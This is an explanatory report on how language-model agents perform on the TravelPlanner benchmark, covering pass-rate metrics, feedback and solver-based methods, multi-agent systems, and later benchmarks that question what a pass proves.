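Even if the agent had always met the budget and the minimum stay, its two weakest points, the other seven rates would multiply to only 35%. Four of those seven were above 90%, but the rates for transportation (60.1%) and staying within the sandbox (76.4%) were low enough that most plans would still have failed.

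### Long inputs, feedback and attention

Several research groups used TravelPlanner during 2024 to find out why models failed at planning when they had all the information. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) first shortened the reference material they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, which raised its final pass rate on the test set from 0.6% to 2.7%. Adding one worked example of a request and its plan raised the rate to 4.9%, and two raised it to 6.5%, above the 4.4% that GPT-4-Turbo had scored with neither change.

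More examples didn't help. The final pass rate was 5.2% with four examples and 5.6% with five, and the model used more entries that weren't in the supplied material. Chen and colleagues think a longer input spreads the model's attention too thinly. The delivery rate was 100% in all these runs, so it reflected neither the improvement nor the decline.

Another experiment tested whether a model could improve a plan after receiving feedback. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the plans and GPT-4-Turbo revised them up to four times. The feedback covered only the commonsense constraints. It came from the benchmark's rules, from one of two language models, or from a generator of random remarks in the right format.

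| Source of feedback | Final pass rate before | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's rules | 7.2% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.2% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.2% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Random remarks | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

GPT-4-Turbo could use accurate feedback but not reliably produce it. When the feedback came from the rules, the first revision improved 46.1% of the plans and made 1.1% worse. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the feedback, the first revision improved 34.4% and made 25.0% worse. It missed real violations and reported false ones, which led to harmful changes in plans that had been fine. The small differences between the language models' feedback and random remarks mean little because there were only 180 validation requests.

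Jian Xie, the first author of TravelPlanner, worked with another group on a study of how much models take account of constraints at all. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, blanked out parts of the input and measured how the probability of the model's plan changed. Let $X$ be the full input, $\hat{X}_i$ the input with part $i$ blanked out, and $y_j$ the $j$-th word of the plan. The score for the effect of part $i$ on that word is

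$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_j \mid \hat{X}_i, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

If a model chose a hotel because it was cheap, blanking out the price should make that choice less likely and so give the price a high score. On a scale where 100 means a part of the input dominates the plan, the constraints scored below 25 for every model in the study. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, cuisine was the only attribute of an item that had much effect on the choice. Many of the plans that stayed within budget may have done so by luck.

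The same method showed that the user's request had less effect on the later days of a plan than on the earlier ones. The models also passed less often on longer trips. The request's weaker effect on later days could explain this, but longer trips are also harder because they involve more cities and choices. All the scores are for open models because OpenAI's interface did not give the researchers the access they needed.

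Newer models did somewhat better on the same task. When given all the information, GPT-4o produced valid plans for 7.8% of the validation requests, and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, did so for 15.6%.

### Rules the agents were not told

One objection to all these scores is that agents lose marks in TravelPlanner for breaking rules they were not given. Under the standard prompt, an agent must use only the data provided, and "all details should align with commonsense". The prompt does not include the rules about minimum stays or against eating at the same restaurant twice.

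The prompt's sample plan is also misleading, because an agent that copied it would fail. It has breakfast at the Olive Tree Cafe in Charlotte on the second day and lunch there on the third, which breaks the rule against repeats. The sample request above it asks for a week in Illinois without flights, but the plan is for three days in Charlotte with a flight each way.

Xie and colleagues withheld the rules to measure whether an agent can apply common sense "without explicit instructions". This worked well for some rules. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, never repeated an attraction in sole-planning mode, although the prompt did not forbid it. Withholding the rule is harder to justify for the minimum stay, which caused the most commonsense failures, because the agent had to realize that a number in a table was a condition of booking.

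The published scores give a rough measure of how much the unstated rules matter. A plan that meets all the hard constraints has also passed the sandbox and completeness checks, which are more or less stated in the prompt. The hard-constraint macro rate is therefore what the final pass rate would have been without the other six commonsense rules. For GPT-4-Turbo, that rate is 23.1% in sole-planning mode and 5.5% in two-stage mode, while the actual final pass rates are 4.4% and 0.6%. The unstated rules account for a large part of the shortfall, but even in sole-planning mode, the easier of the two, more than three-quarters of the plans would have failed on requirements the agent had been given.

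Telling agents the rules is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Miin and Wei (2024), in *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning*, identified the constraints that GPT-4-Turbo failed most often and named them in the prompt. Its final pass rate on the validation set rose from 5.55% (10 plans) to 12.78% (23 plans). But they also put the reference material into a clearer format, so naming the constraints may not explain the whole increase.

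With GPT-4o's summary of the scoring script as the prompt instead, only five plans passed. Adding a worked example to the summary raised the number to 12. A full list of rules was evidently less useful to the model than a short reminder of the ones it tended to break.

In the attribution study, Xie and colleagues also gave models general planning advice, which they call insights. Some of it came from the models' own failed attempts, and some came from a human-written list that covers all the benchmark's rules, including minimum stays. The researchers used the list only for analysis and kept the results off the leaderboard, whose rules forbid such hints.

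With insights in the prompt, GPT-4o met all the commonsense constraints in 41.7% of its plans, up from 31.1%. But it met all the hard constraints in 27.2%, down from 31.1%, and its final pass rate rose from 7.8% to 8.3%, a gain of one plan.

Training on examples helped more than giving instructions. After further training on the 45 human-written plans in the training set, 68.9% of GPT-4o's plans met all the commonsense constraints and 25.0% passed overall. The share that met all the hard constraints rose less, to 39.4%, so users' stated requirements were now the main obstacle. A model can evidently learn TravelPlanner's commonsense constraints from a few dozen plans, but keeping within a budget is harder to learn because the right choices differ from one request to the next.

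Later designers have mostly kept the principle while disputing some of the rules. Choi and colleagues dropped constraints they considered unrealistic when they adapted TravelPlanner to live web searches. *VeriTrip* still tests common sense without explicit instructions, but does not score it separately from the user's requirements, on the grounds that a good plan has to satisfy both.

### Reporting delivery without validity

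A final pass rate near zero is of little use for comparing systems, and some researchers left it out. Hua and colleagues sped up agents by having a quick agent guess the next steps while a slower, more capable one checks them. This cut the average time for a TravelPlanner request by 19% to 25%. To see whether the plans got worse, they reported the delivery rate and the commonsense micro pass rate, which they call "the only two metrics with non-trivial results".

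In three comparisons of an agent with and without the faster method, the delivery rate was 55.6% in all six cases. The commonsense micro rate was lower with the faster method each time, by between 5.7 and 7 percentage points. Judged by delivery rate alone, the faster method would have appeared to have no drawback. Even together, the two rates don't show whether either version of the agent ever produced a usable plan.

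## Checkers and solvers added to the language model, 2024 to 2026

Researchers began to narrow the gap when they stopped accepting the model's draft as the final plan. In 2024 one group added programs that check each draft and return a list of its errors. Another group had the model write down the constraints and used a solver to choose the flights, meals and rooms. The solver raised the final pass rate much more than the checking programs did, and it changed what an undelivered plan means.

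### Draft, check and redraft

In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and separate programs accept or reject it. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode, where the model has all the information from the start.

The model writes a plan in ordinary text, then converts it into a structured format. One checker tests the format, because the others cannot process a plan with missing fields. The remaining checkers test the plan against the benchmark's commonsense and hard constraints. Any checker that finds a violation returns a message describing it. A control program adds all the messages to the original prompt, and the model writes a new plan. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or after ten rounds.

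For the invented Nashville trip, one checker would report that the plan violates the minimum stay, and another would report that it exceeds the budget. The model would then have to find a change that fixes both problems without causing a new one.

With this loop, GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate on the 180 validation requests rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from eight valid plans to 37. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from no valid plans to nine. It produced five with only the commonsense checkers, three with only the hard-constraint checkers, and two with only the format checker.

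After ten rounds of accurate feedback, four-fifths of GPT-4-Turbo's plans were still invalid. The feedback most often concerned the budget, the accommodation and the accuracy of the plan's details. Gundawar and colleagues point out that these problems are connected, since changing the accommodation can affect both the transport and the budget. A model told that its plan is too expensive still has to find a cheaper combination of flights, rooms and meals that meets all the other requirements.

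### From a sentence to a formula

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), Hao, Zhang and colleagues used a solver called Z3 to search for that combination. Z3 can also prove that no valid combination exists. The language model only translates the request.

The model translates the request in two stages. It first writes a list of steps in plain English, grouped under nine headings such as dates, restaurants and budget. It then turns each step into code that searches the sandbox and gives the constraints to the solver. The prompts contain three example requests with steps and code that the researchers wrote by hand, and the model follows their pattern for new requests.

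One of the examples is a five-day trip for three people from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota. The request includes the sentence "We have a budget of $7,900." The steps for this sentence set a limit of 7,900, add up the costs of transport, restaurants and accommodation, and require the total to stay within the limit. As a formula, the constraint is

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + 3\,(m_1 + \dots + m_{15}) + n_1 r_1 h_1 + n_2 r_2 h_2 \le 7900$$

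$T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are the costs of the three journeys between cities. The travellers have said they don't want to drive. A flight costs three times the fare, and a taxi, which holds up to four people, costs one dollar per kilometre. The party eats up to 15 meals, and $m_i$ is the price per person of meal $i$, or zero if the party skips it. In city $c$, the party spends $n_c$ nights in $r_c$ rooms, each costing $h_c$ a night.

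The solver chooses the cities, flights, restaurants and lodgings, and each choice determines some of these numbers. The number of nights also appears in a second constraint, $n_c \ge s_c$, where $s_c$ is the minimum stay at the lodging in city $c$. The solver has to satisfy both constraints.

In the resulting plan, the party travels by taxi throughout. The taxis cost 1,821 + 105 + 1,919 = 3,845 dollars, which leaves 4,055 dollars for meals and four nights' lodging. The plan stays within the budget, although the first taxi ride takes more than 16 hours.

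The system starts with only the request, as an agent does in two-stage mode. The generated code collects the options for all the candidate cities in bulk, so the model doesn't have to choose each lookup or record each price. The solver has a 30-minute time limit instead of a step limit. With GPT-4, a request took about four minutes on average and cost $0.74. The solver took 38 seconds of that time, and writing code took most of the rest.

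On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, the system delivered plans for 95.4% and had a final pass rate of 93.9% when Claude 3 Opus did the translating. With GPT-4, the figures were 91.5% and 90.2%. GPT-4's final pass rate rose to 97.0% when it first summarized each request in a fixed format. o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, passed 10.0% of the validation requests when given all the necessary information and asked to write the plans itself.

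### Why a verified system fails by delivering nothing

If a system delivers a plan only after confirming that it meets every constraint in the benchmark, every delivered plan is valid. Then $V = D$, and the delivery rate equals the final pass rate even if the system can solve only a few requests.

LLM-Modulo could have withheld the plans that its checkers rejected. It delivered a plan for each of the 180 requests, and 143 of those plans were invalid. If its checkers give the same results as the benchmark's scripts, they had rejected all 143 in the last round. Withholding them would have cut the delivery rate from 100% to 20.6% without changing the final pass rate, and every delivered plan would have been valid.

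With Claude 3 Opus, the solver method failed on 61 of the 1,000 test requests, and in 46 of those cases it delivered no plan. By contrast, when GPT-4-Turbo worked alone in two-stage mode, almost all its failures were invalid plans.

The pattern also appears in a later test of the same method. For Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, it was the strongest rival to their own system. They ran it on the validation set with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, and reported delivery and final pass rates for each level of difficulty. With 60 requests at each level, the rates convert to these numbers of plans:

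| Difficulty | Delivery rate | Final pass rate | Valid plans | Invalid plans | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 85.0% | 51 | 5 | 4 |
| Medium | 91.7% | 90.0% | 54 | 1 | 5 |
| Hard | 85.0% | 80.0% | 48 | 3 | 9 |

Of the 27 failures, 18 were missing plans. The delivery rate also fell on hard requests, which does not necessarily happen with an ordinary agent. In the same comparison, EvoAgent, which has no solver, delivered a plan for every request at every difficulty level, but its final pass rate was 6.7% on easy requests and 3.3% on hard ones.

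The solver guarantees only that a plan satisfies the formulas it receives, which probably explains the nine invalid plans. All the delivered plans met all eight commonsense constraints. At each level, the same number of plans met the budget as passed overall, so all nine invalid plans must have failed the budget check. The solver had satisfied the budget formula it received, so the formula was probably wrong, perhaps because the generated code miscounted rooms or people. The commonsense constraints are the same for every request, so the model can copy them from the examples, but it has to translate the user's own constraints each time.

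A weaker translator makes this problem much worse. With Mistral-7B, the solver method delivered 102 of the 180 plans, but only 60 were valid. The other 42 again met every commonsense constraint but violated something the user had asked for.

Missing plans have several causes. In the original experiments, the solver ran out of time on only 1.3% of the validation and test requests, or about 15 of 1,180. Faulty code presumably caused many of the other missing plans. The model can also misstate a constraint so badly that no plan satisfies it, and the solver then reports that a feasible request is impossible.

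### When the request really is impossible

When a request has no solution, delivering no plan is correct. Z3 can also identify a set of constraints that cannot all be met together, which the language model can then explain to the user. In one case, the conflict was in the first leg of the trip. The model searched for flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, found none, looked up which cities did have flights and suggested one of them as a new destination. If the user agrees to a change like this, the model edits the code and the solver runs again; otherwise, the model suggests another change.

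TravelPlanner cannot test this ability, because every request in it has at least one valid plan. Hao and colleagues therefore wrote 39 infeasible requests for international trips in Christmas week 2023, and altered 12 TravelPlanner requests to make them infeasible. Most of the Christmas requests had more than one fault, such as a budget too low for the trip and an airline that did not fly the route. The researchers simulated one kind of user who accepted every suggestion and others who each refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destinations.

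Averaged over the simulated users, the system found a feasible version of 78.6% of the Christmas requests and 85.0% of the altered TravelPlanner requests within ten rounds. With 20 rounds, these figures rose to 81.6% and 91.7%. Success depended heavily on the user's flexibility. For the Christmas requests, the system succeeded 35 times out of 39 with the user who accepted everything, but only 23 times with the user who would not raise the budget.

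Without the solver, the language model repaired only about a quarter of the requests in each set. This comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution, because the version without it had to make all its suggestions at once and could not try again. A fairer comparison is with a version that kept the solver but did not tell the model which constraints conflicted. That version repaired 63.7% of the Christmas requests in ten rounds, about 15 percentage points fewer than the full system.

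A success in these experiments is a plan for a changed request. Neither the delivery rate nor the final pass rate was designed to count such plans. TREK also includes infeasible requests and scores how agents respond to them.

### Dividing the work among several agents

From 2025, several groups tried to raise the final pass rate by dividing the work among multiple agents instead of giving the whole problem to a solver. The agents were usually copies of the same model with different instructions.

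Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, studied how agents should share what they find. In their system, separate agents research transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Every search result goes automatically into a shared notebook that the agent writing the plan can read. With GPT-4o, the notebook raised the final pass rate from 1.25% to 5% and reduced the number of flights and places the system invented.

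Another agent, the orchestrator, decides which specialist acts next and can send the work back to one that has already acted. If dinner takes the trip over budget, for example, it can ask the transport agent for a cheaper flight. With Claude Sonnet 4, replacing a fixed order of turns with the orchestrator raised the final pass rate from 15% to 25% and lowered the delivery rate from 96.25% to 87.5%. All the rates are multiples of 1.25%, which fits a sample of 80 requests. With that sample size, valid plans would have risen from 12 to 20 and delivered plans would have fallen from 77 to 70.

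Ou and colleagues suggest that the system was "trying harder" and had become more selective about which plans to accept. They also report that some conversations reached a cut-off before producing a plan, which is enough to explain the drop. Of the 70 plans the system delivered, 50 were invalid, so it was not strictly withholding bad plans.

ATLAS, the Google Cloud system, addresses rules that nobody has stated. One agent searches, and another compiles a list of constraints from the request, the search results and general knowledge. A planner writes a draft, and a checker compares it with the list. The checker is a language model, unlike those in LLM-Modulo. It can mark the plan as valid, send it back for revision, or conclude that no plan is possible with the information found so far. In the last case, another agent recommends a new search, such as looking in another city for private rooms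 that accept young children.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS had a final pass rate of 31.1% on the validation set when it checked each draft up to three times. Allowing up to five extra rounds of searching raised the rate to 44.4%. More checks without more searching had almost no effect, because a planner cannot fix a draft if none of the lodgings found so far is suitable. On the test set, ATLAS delivered a plan for every task, and 35.0% of the plans were valid.

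Choi and colleagues also tested ATLAS on live web searches, with a simulated user who pointed out any violations after each plan. The final pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after two rounds of feedback. This feedback came from the evaluation itself, so the system had a reliable checker that an ordinary user could not provide. The live web also had more options than the sandbox, which made valid plans easier to find.

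In *HiMAP-Travel*, a coordinator assigns each day a city and a suggested budget, and separate agents then plan the days in parallel. A shared ledger records the money spent, the restaurants and attractions in use, and the means of transport. The ledger is an ordinary program that rejects any choice that would exceed the budget, repeat a place or mix incompatible kinds of transport. If an agent cannot complete its day, it reports the problem and the coordinator revises the assignments.

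The system uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests. It reached 52.65% on the test set, compared with 43.98% for the same model with the same training but no division into days. On the validation set, removing the ledger lowered the final pass rate from 52.8% to 43.2%. The delivery rate was still 100%, because after three failed attempts the system submits the highest-scoring one, even if it is not feasible.

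Behavior Forest, a system built by Yuan and colleagues, plans a trip with four decision structures called behavior trees, one each for transport, accommodation, dining and attractions. Each tree prompts the language model for options that meet its own constraints. A coordinating program then checks the combined options against constraints that affect all four trees, chiefly the budget, and records failed combinations so that the system does not retry them. Without this coordination, the final pass rate in two-stage mode fell from 91.7% to 75.6%.

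The results below come from different models and sets of requests, so small differences between systems mean little. The solver method's code searched for information itself, as agents do in two-stage mode.

| System | Model | Information given in advance? | Requests | Delivery rate | Final pass rate | Pass rate among delivered plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | 180 (validation) | 100% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
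| Solver method | Claude 3 Opus | No | 1,000 (test) | 95.4% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Notebook and orchestrator | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Probably 80 | 87.5% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 1,000 (test) | 100% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, trained | No | 1,000 (test) | 100% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | No | 180 (validation) | 100% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
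| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 180 (validation) | 100% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

Yuan and colleagues list LLM-Modulo's 20.6% among the two-stage results, which makes it look better than it was, since the model did no searching.

The Behavior Forest paper compared its method with the solver method, using DeepSeek-V3 and the same requests for both. Behavior Forest delivered 165 valid plans and 15 invalid ones, while the solver method delivered 153 valid plans and nine invalid ones. The share of delivered plans that were valid was therefore slightly higher for the solver method, at 94.4% compared with 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, Behavior Forest produced 137 valid plans and the solver method 136.

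### Did the systems know the rules in advance?

Many of these systems have the benchmark's scoring rules built in. LLM-Modulo's checkers are TravelPlanner's constraints written as programs. The examples in the solver method's prompt require a different restaurant for every meal, stays that meet each lodging's minimum, and no mixing of self-driving with flights or taxis. HiMAP-Travel's ledger enforces three of the benchmark's rules. Behavior Forest never repeated a restaurant or an attraction in two-stage mode, which suggests its designers built in those rules too.

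Choi and colleagues object that the solver method's 93.9% depends on "benchmark-specific knowledge" that would not be available in practice, where an agent has to discover the constraints for itself. On this view, comparing the method with agents that had to guess the rules is unfair, and the method may fail when a request contains a new kind of constraint.

Knowing the rules does help. In ATLAS's own experiments, telling the system not to repeat restaurants or combine flights with self-driving raised its final pass rate on the validation set from 44.4% to 59.4%. But this knowledge cannot explain most of the solver method's advantage. LLM-Modulo also had the benchmark's rules, along with all the travel information, and GPT-4-Turbo reached only 20.6% with it. On the same 180 requests, the solver method reached 93.3% with GPT-4. LLM-Modulo could recognize a valid plan, as the solver method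 could, but it could not search for one systematically.

The second part is harder to settle. Hao and colleagues reply that other successful methods also need task-specific work, and that developers do this work once, so users only have to type a request. When they had GPT-4o reword all the prompts, including the examples, separately for each validation request, the final pass rate with GPT-4 fell from 93.3% to 86.7%. This shows that the method does not depend much on exact wording, but the reworded prompts still contained the same rules.

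The Christmas requests are better evidence because they include constraints that TravelPlanner lacks, such as non-stop flights, particular airlines and types of attraction. The researchers added a few lines describing these constraints to the prompt, and the model wrote suitable steps without new examples. All 39 requests were infeasible as written, so they do not give an ordinary final pass rate for the new constraints, but the successful repairs suggest that the translation usually worked.

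The researchers also tested the system on four problems unrelated to travel, with 25 cases each. The prompt had one travel example and a short description of the new problem. The system found the best solution in every case of a route-planning problem and in 92% of cases in two others, which involved picking blocks and assigning tasks to robots. It did so in 72% of cases in the fourth, which involved planning a robot's route through a warehouse. In four of the seven warehouse failures, it delivered nothing because the model had written constraints that contradicted each other.

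Gundawar and colleagues defend checkers in a similar way. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the checking programs, and it produced usable versions of eight, including those for the budget, cuisines and repeated restaurants. Most needed only small corrections, such as to the syntax. However, each request explained what the program should check, so the model did not have to discover the rules itself.

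In all these experiments, someone described the new constraint to the system before the system had to handle it. That may be realistic for a travel company, which could write down its own booking rules, but it is less realistic for the wishes of individual customers. Even a small change in wording can make the translation fail. Given "no shared room", for example, Mistral-Large looked for lodging of a type called "not shared room", which does not exist, instead of excluding shared rooms. In one version of the system, this mistake caused about half of that model's missing plans. The researchers attribute it to the examples, which did not include this room type, though the plain-English version of their prompt does include it.

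A constraint that nobody described in advance, like some in the later benchmark *ChinaTravel*, can therefore cause two kinds of failure. If the model mistranslates it, the solver may find no plan, as happened with the shared rooms. If the model leaves it out, the solver can return a plan that satisfies every formula but not the user's request, and the system will deliver that plan as verified.

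## Doubts about what a pass proves, late 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024, a solver could plan more than 90% of TravelPlanner's trips correctly, and researchers began to question what such a score proved. Some thought the final pass rate was too strict because one small flaw fails a whole plan, while others thought it was too lenient because a plan can satisfy every rule and still make a poor trip. Both objections led to new benchmarks and scoring methods.

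### Too strict and too lenient

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TripTailor* that a plan slightly over budget can still be very good, and that constraints in a task as open-ended as travel should be flexible. A strict score also cannot rank plans that all fail. In *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o delivered 96.0% of the seven-day plans, but none passed, so they all scored zero even though their mealtimes and routes differed.

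*TravelEval* makes the opposite case, that "constraint satisfaction is not equivalent to itinerary quality". It gives the example of two plans that both meet the user's constraints, one of which wastes hours on a badly organized route. Shen and colleagues also make this objection. The two views are compatible, since a benchmark can be rigid about the price of dinner and have no rule about the route.

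Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) add in *TripScore* that strict tests suit only a minority of users. Qu and several co-authors work for the travel company Trip.com. They examined more than 300,000 requests to a planning service they run. In 39.3% of these, the user gave only the destinations and the length of the trip. Another 38.3% were in the user's own words, and only 22.4% used the checklist of detailed preferences. If a user states almost no requirements, a test of stated requirements can show very little about the plan.

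### A small language for requirements

A high pass rate may also show only that a system can handle a few kinds of requirement. TravelPlanner has five kinds of hard constraint. Its users can limit the cost of the whole trip but not the cost of meals, and they cannot ask to reach Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. Each new kind of request would need a new checking program.

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the menu with a small formal language that resembles the programming language Python. Its basic functions look up facts about an activity in the plan, such as its type, cost or finishing time. The designers can combine these functions with arithmetic, comparisons, and words such as "and", "or" and "not". For example, to check that meals cost no more than 1,000 yuan, a short program adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and compares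 the total with 1,000.

ChinaTravel scores two kinds of constraint separately. The 25 environmental constraints require the trip to be physically possible, with places that exist in the right city, trains that run, and accurate times. The logical constraints are the user's requirements, written in the formal language. As in TravelPlanner, each kind has a micro and a macro pass rate, and a plan must satisfy every constraint of both kinds to pass.

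A plan can appear to meet a budget by giving false prices, so Shao and colleagues added a measure that ignores such successes:

$$\text{conditional logical pass rate} = \frac{\text{requirements met by plans that pass every environmental check}}{\text{all requirements in all requests}}$$

Under the conditional rate, a plan that meets five of six requirements earns credit for five, but only if it is physically possible. Given one worked example, GPT-4o met 89.4% of users' requirements on 300 easy requests, but its conditional rate was zero because none of its plans was possible. TravelPlanner applies a similar but looser condition, since a plan has to pass only two of the eight commonsense checks.

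The language can also express a preference, such as seeing as many attractions as possible. The program then returns a number instead of a pass or a fail. Shao and colleagues consider it meaningful to compare plans by this number only if the plans have met all the constraints.

### What happened with requests from people

A language model wrote ChinaTravel's easy and medium requests. Shao and colleagues used questionnaires to collect the harder ones, keeping 154 of more than 250 replies. They later collected another 1,000 requests through a survey platform.

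Their own system for these requests combines a language model with a search program. The model translates the request into the formal language. The search program then builds the trip one activity at a time, choosing among places that the model has ranked, and goes back to try another option when the finished plan breaks a constraint. If it finds no fully valid plan within five minutes, it returns the best physically possible plan so far, or nothing if it has none. The hybrid therefore delivers no plan when its search fails, whereas an ordinary agent's plan counts as undelivered when the answer is badly formatted.

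The results below are for the 154 requests. "Formulas supplied" means the system received a correct translation of the request instead of producing its own.

| System | Model | Delivery rate | All the user's requirements met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no worked example | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 32.5% | 0% |
| ReAct, one worked example | GPT-4o | 69.5% | 46.8% | 0% |
| LLM-Modulo, checks supplied | GPT-4o | 91.5% | 66.2% | 3.2% |
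| Hybrid | DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| Hybrid, formulas supplied | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 46.1% | 45.4% |

The hybrid delivered about half as many plans as GPT-4o did in its first run, but 57 of the hybrid's plans were valid and none of GPT-4o's were. Without a search program, the best result was five valid plans, by GPT-4o using LLM-Modulo with the correct checks supplied. Without those checks, the best was four, by DeepSeek-V3. The hybrid delivered plans for 44.6% of the 1,000 later requests and had a final pass rate of 23.3%, so about half of the plans it delivered were valid.

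Methods that had done well on TravelPlanner did badly here. *TTG*, which also turns the request into equations for a solver, passed 91.7% of TravelPlanner's validation requests but only two of these 154. Its main difficulty was the number of constraints, about 600,000 for a two-day trip, even after the researchers had cut the choice to 22 places and divided the day into one-hour slots.

Shao and colleagues also tested how well models translate unfamiliar combinations of constraints. They hid place names and compared the structure of each model's formula with that of the correct one. The two matched 93% of the time for familiar structures and 12% of the time for unfamiliar ones, which made up 84% of cases. The test may be somewhat harsh, since formulas with different structures can have the same meaning, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

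Checking the grammar of the formulas did not solve this. When the checker rejected a translation, models tended to drop constraints while correcting it, and GPT-4o ended up with about two fewer constraints per request than DeepSeek-V3.

Qu and colleagues found a cruder kind of mistranslation when they adapted the hybrid to their own users' requests. One user was going to Beijing, had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The system searched for attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest", found neither, and reported that the request was impossible.

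Shao and colleagues conclude that translation is the main bottleneck, but their results on the 154 requests suggest that search matters at least as much. Supplying correct formulas raised the number of valid plans from 57 to 70. The other 84 requests still failed, and for 64 of those the system delivered no plan.

### Graded scores for meals, distances and order

Chaudhuri and colleagues kept TravelPlanner's pass rates for their 1,000 trips in the United States and added five continuous scores. The meal score is highest when a meal has a typical time and length, and falls as the plan departs from them. The attraction score does the same for visits, allowing for the number of attractions in the day and whether the traveller is laid-back or adventurous. The ordering score measures how many changes would turn a day's list of stops into the list in a human-written plan. The persona score uses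 a language model to measure how similar in meaning the description of the traveller is to the names of the places.

The spatial score depends on the distance $d$ from each place to the nearest public transport stop. With $d$ in metres, which the size of the decay rate implies, it is

$$S(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.5 \times \dfrac{d}{5000} & \text{if } d \le 5000 \\[2ex] 0.5 \times e^{-0.0002\,(d - 5000)} & \text{if } d > 5000 \end{cases}$$

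Suppose a plan includes a museum 500 metres from a stop, a restaurant 2 km from a stop and a hotel 10 km from a stop. The museum scores 0.95, the restaurant 0.80 and the hotel $0.5 \times e^{-1}$, or about 0.18. The plan's score is the average of the three, 0.64. A pass-or-fail rule with a limit of 5 km would reject this plan whether the hotel were 10 km or 50 km from a stop.

But the formula does not include distances between the places themselves. A plan that crosses the city four times a day would get a perfect score if every place were next to a station, so the score misses the kind of fault that *TravelEval* criticizes.

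Chaudhuri and colleagues set the parameters of their scores largely from plans that 25 graduate students wrote. A high meal score therefore means that the mealtimes resemble the students' choices, not that travellers would like the plan. The ordering score compares each plan with a single answer, although a request may have many good ones.

In one experiment, they told GPT-4o the typical times and durations that the graded scores are based on. All five scores then rose on both three-day and five-day trips, with the meal score for three-day trips going from 0.56 to 0.70. But the final pass rate fell from 3.47% to 1.74% on three-day trips and from 1.74% to 0.43% on five-day trips. These percentages fit samples of 230 requests, in which case the number of valid plans fell from eight to four and from four to one. Drops this small could be due to chance, but the graded scores alone would have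 shown only improvement.

### Comparison with itineraries made by people

Shen and colleagues tested quality more directly by comparing models' plans with well-rated itineraries published by online travel agencies. For each of 703 test requests, the model received a selection of flights, trains, hotels, restaurants and attractions that included everything in the human-made plan. To pass, the model's plan had to be complete, use real places, keep to the budget and avoid repeats. Every restaurant also had to be within the user's price range, and every visit had to last about as long as recommended.

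A plan that passed then had to be judged at least as good as the human-made one to count towards the "final surpassing rate".

| System | Final pass rate | Final surpassing rate | Surpassing rate among passing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 9.4% | 51% |
| Fixed workflow with GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 16.2% | 26% |

Fewer than 10% of the plans that the models wrote by themselves reached the human level. The fixed workflow, which chooses the transport first, then the attractions, and then nearby restaurants and a central hotel, did better on both measures. Its final pass rate was almost three times GPT-4o's, but its surpassing rate was only about twice as high. The judges rated about three-quarters of its passing plans worse than the human-made ones.

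The judges were two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained to match itineraries to requests. A plan needed the approval of either the language models or the trained model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had also written some of the plans. The researchers ran each comparison with the plans in both orders to reduce bias.

Shen and colleagues checked the judges against a manual ranking of 100 plans. The judges approved 90% of the plans that people had ranked ahead, but only 61% of their approvals matched the manual ranking. These figures are consistent with people ranking 21 plans ahead and the judges approving 19 of those plus 12 others. If the judges wrongly approve plans at the same rate elsewhere, the true share of plans at human level is even lower than the table suggests.

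However, the human-made plans had an advantage, because a language model had written each request from the human-made itinerary, so the two already matched. Distances are better evidence because they don't depend on a judge. The average straight-line distance between consecutive stops, which none of the pass rules covers, was 17.1 km in GPT-4o's plans and 7.3 km in the human-made ones.

The same results offer some support for the complaint about strictness. The language-model judges preferred 22.5% of DeepSeek-V3's plans to the human-made ones, but only 7.8% of its plans both passed and won either judge's approval. The judges therefore preferred at least 14.7% of its plans even though those plans failed the rules. At most 6.7% of all its plans had invented or missing details, so at least 8% were preferred by the judges, complete, and based on real places, but failed on something like a meal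 price or the length of a visit.

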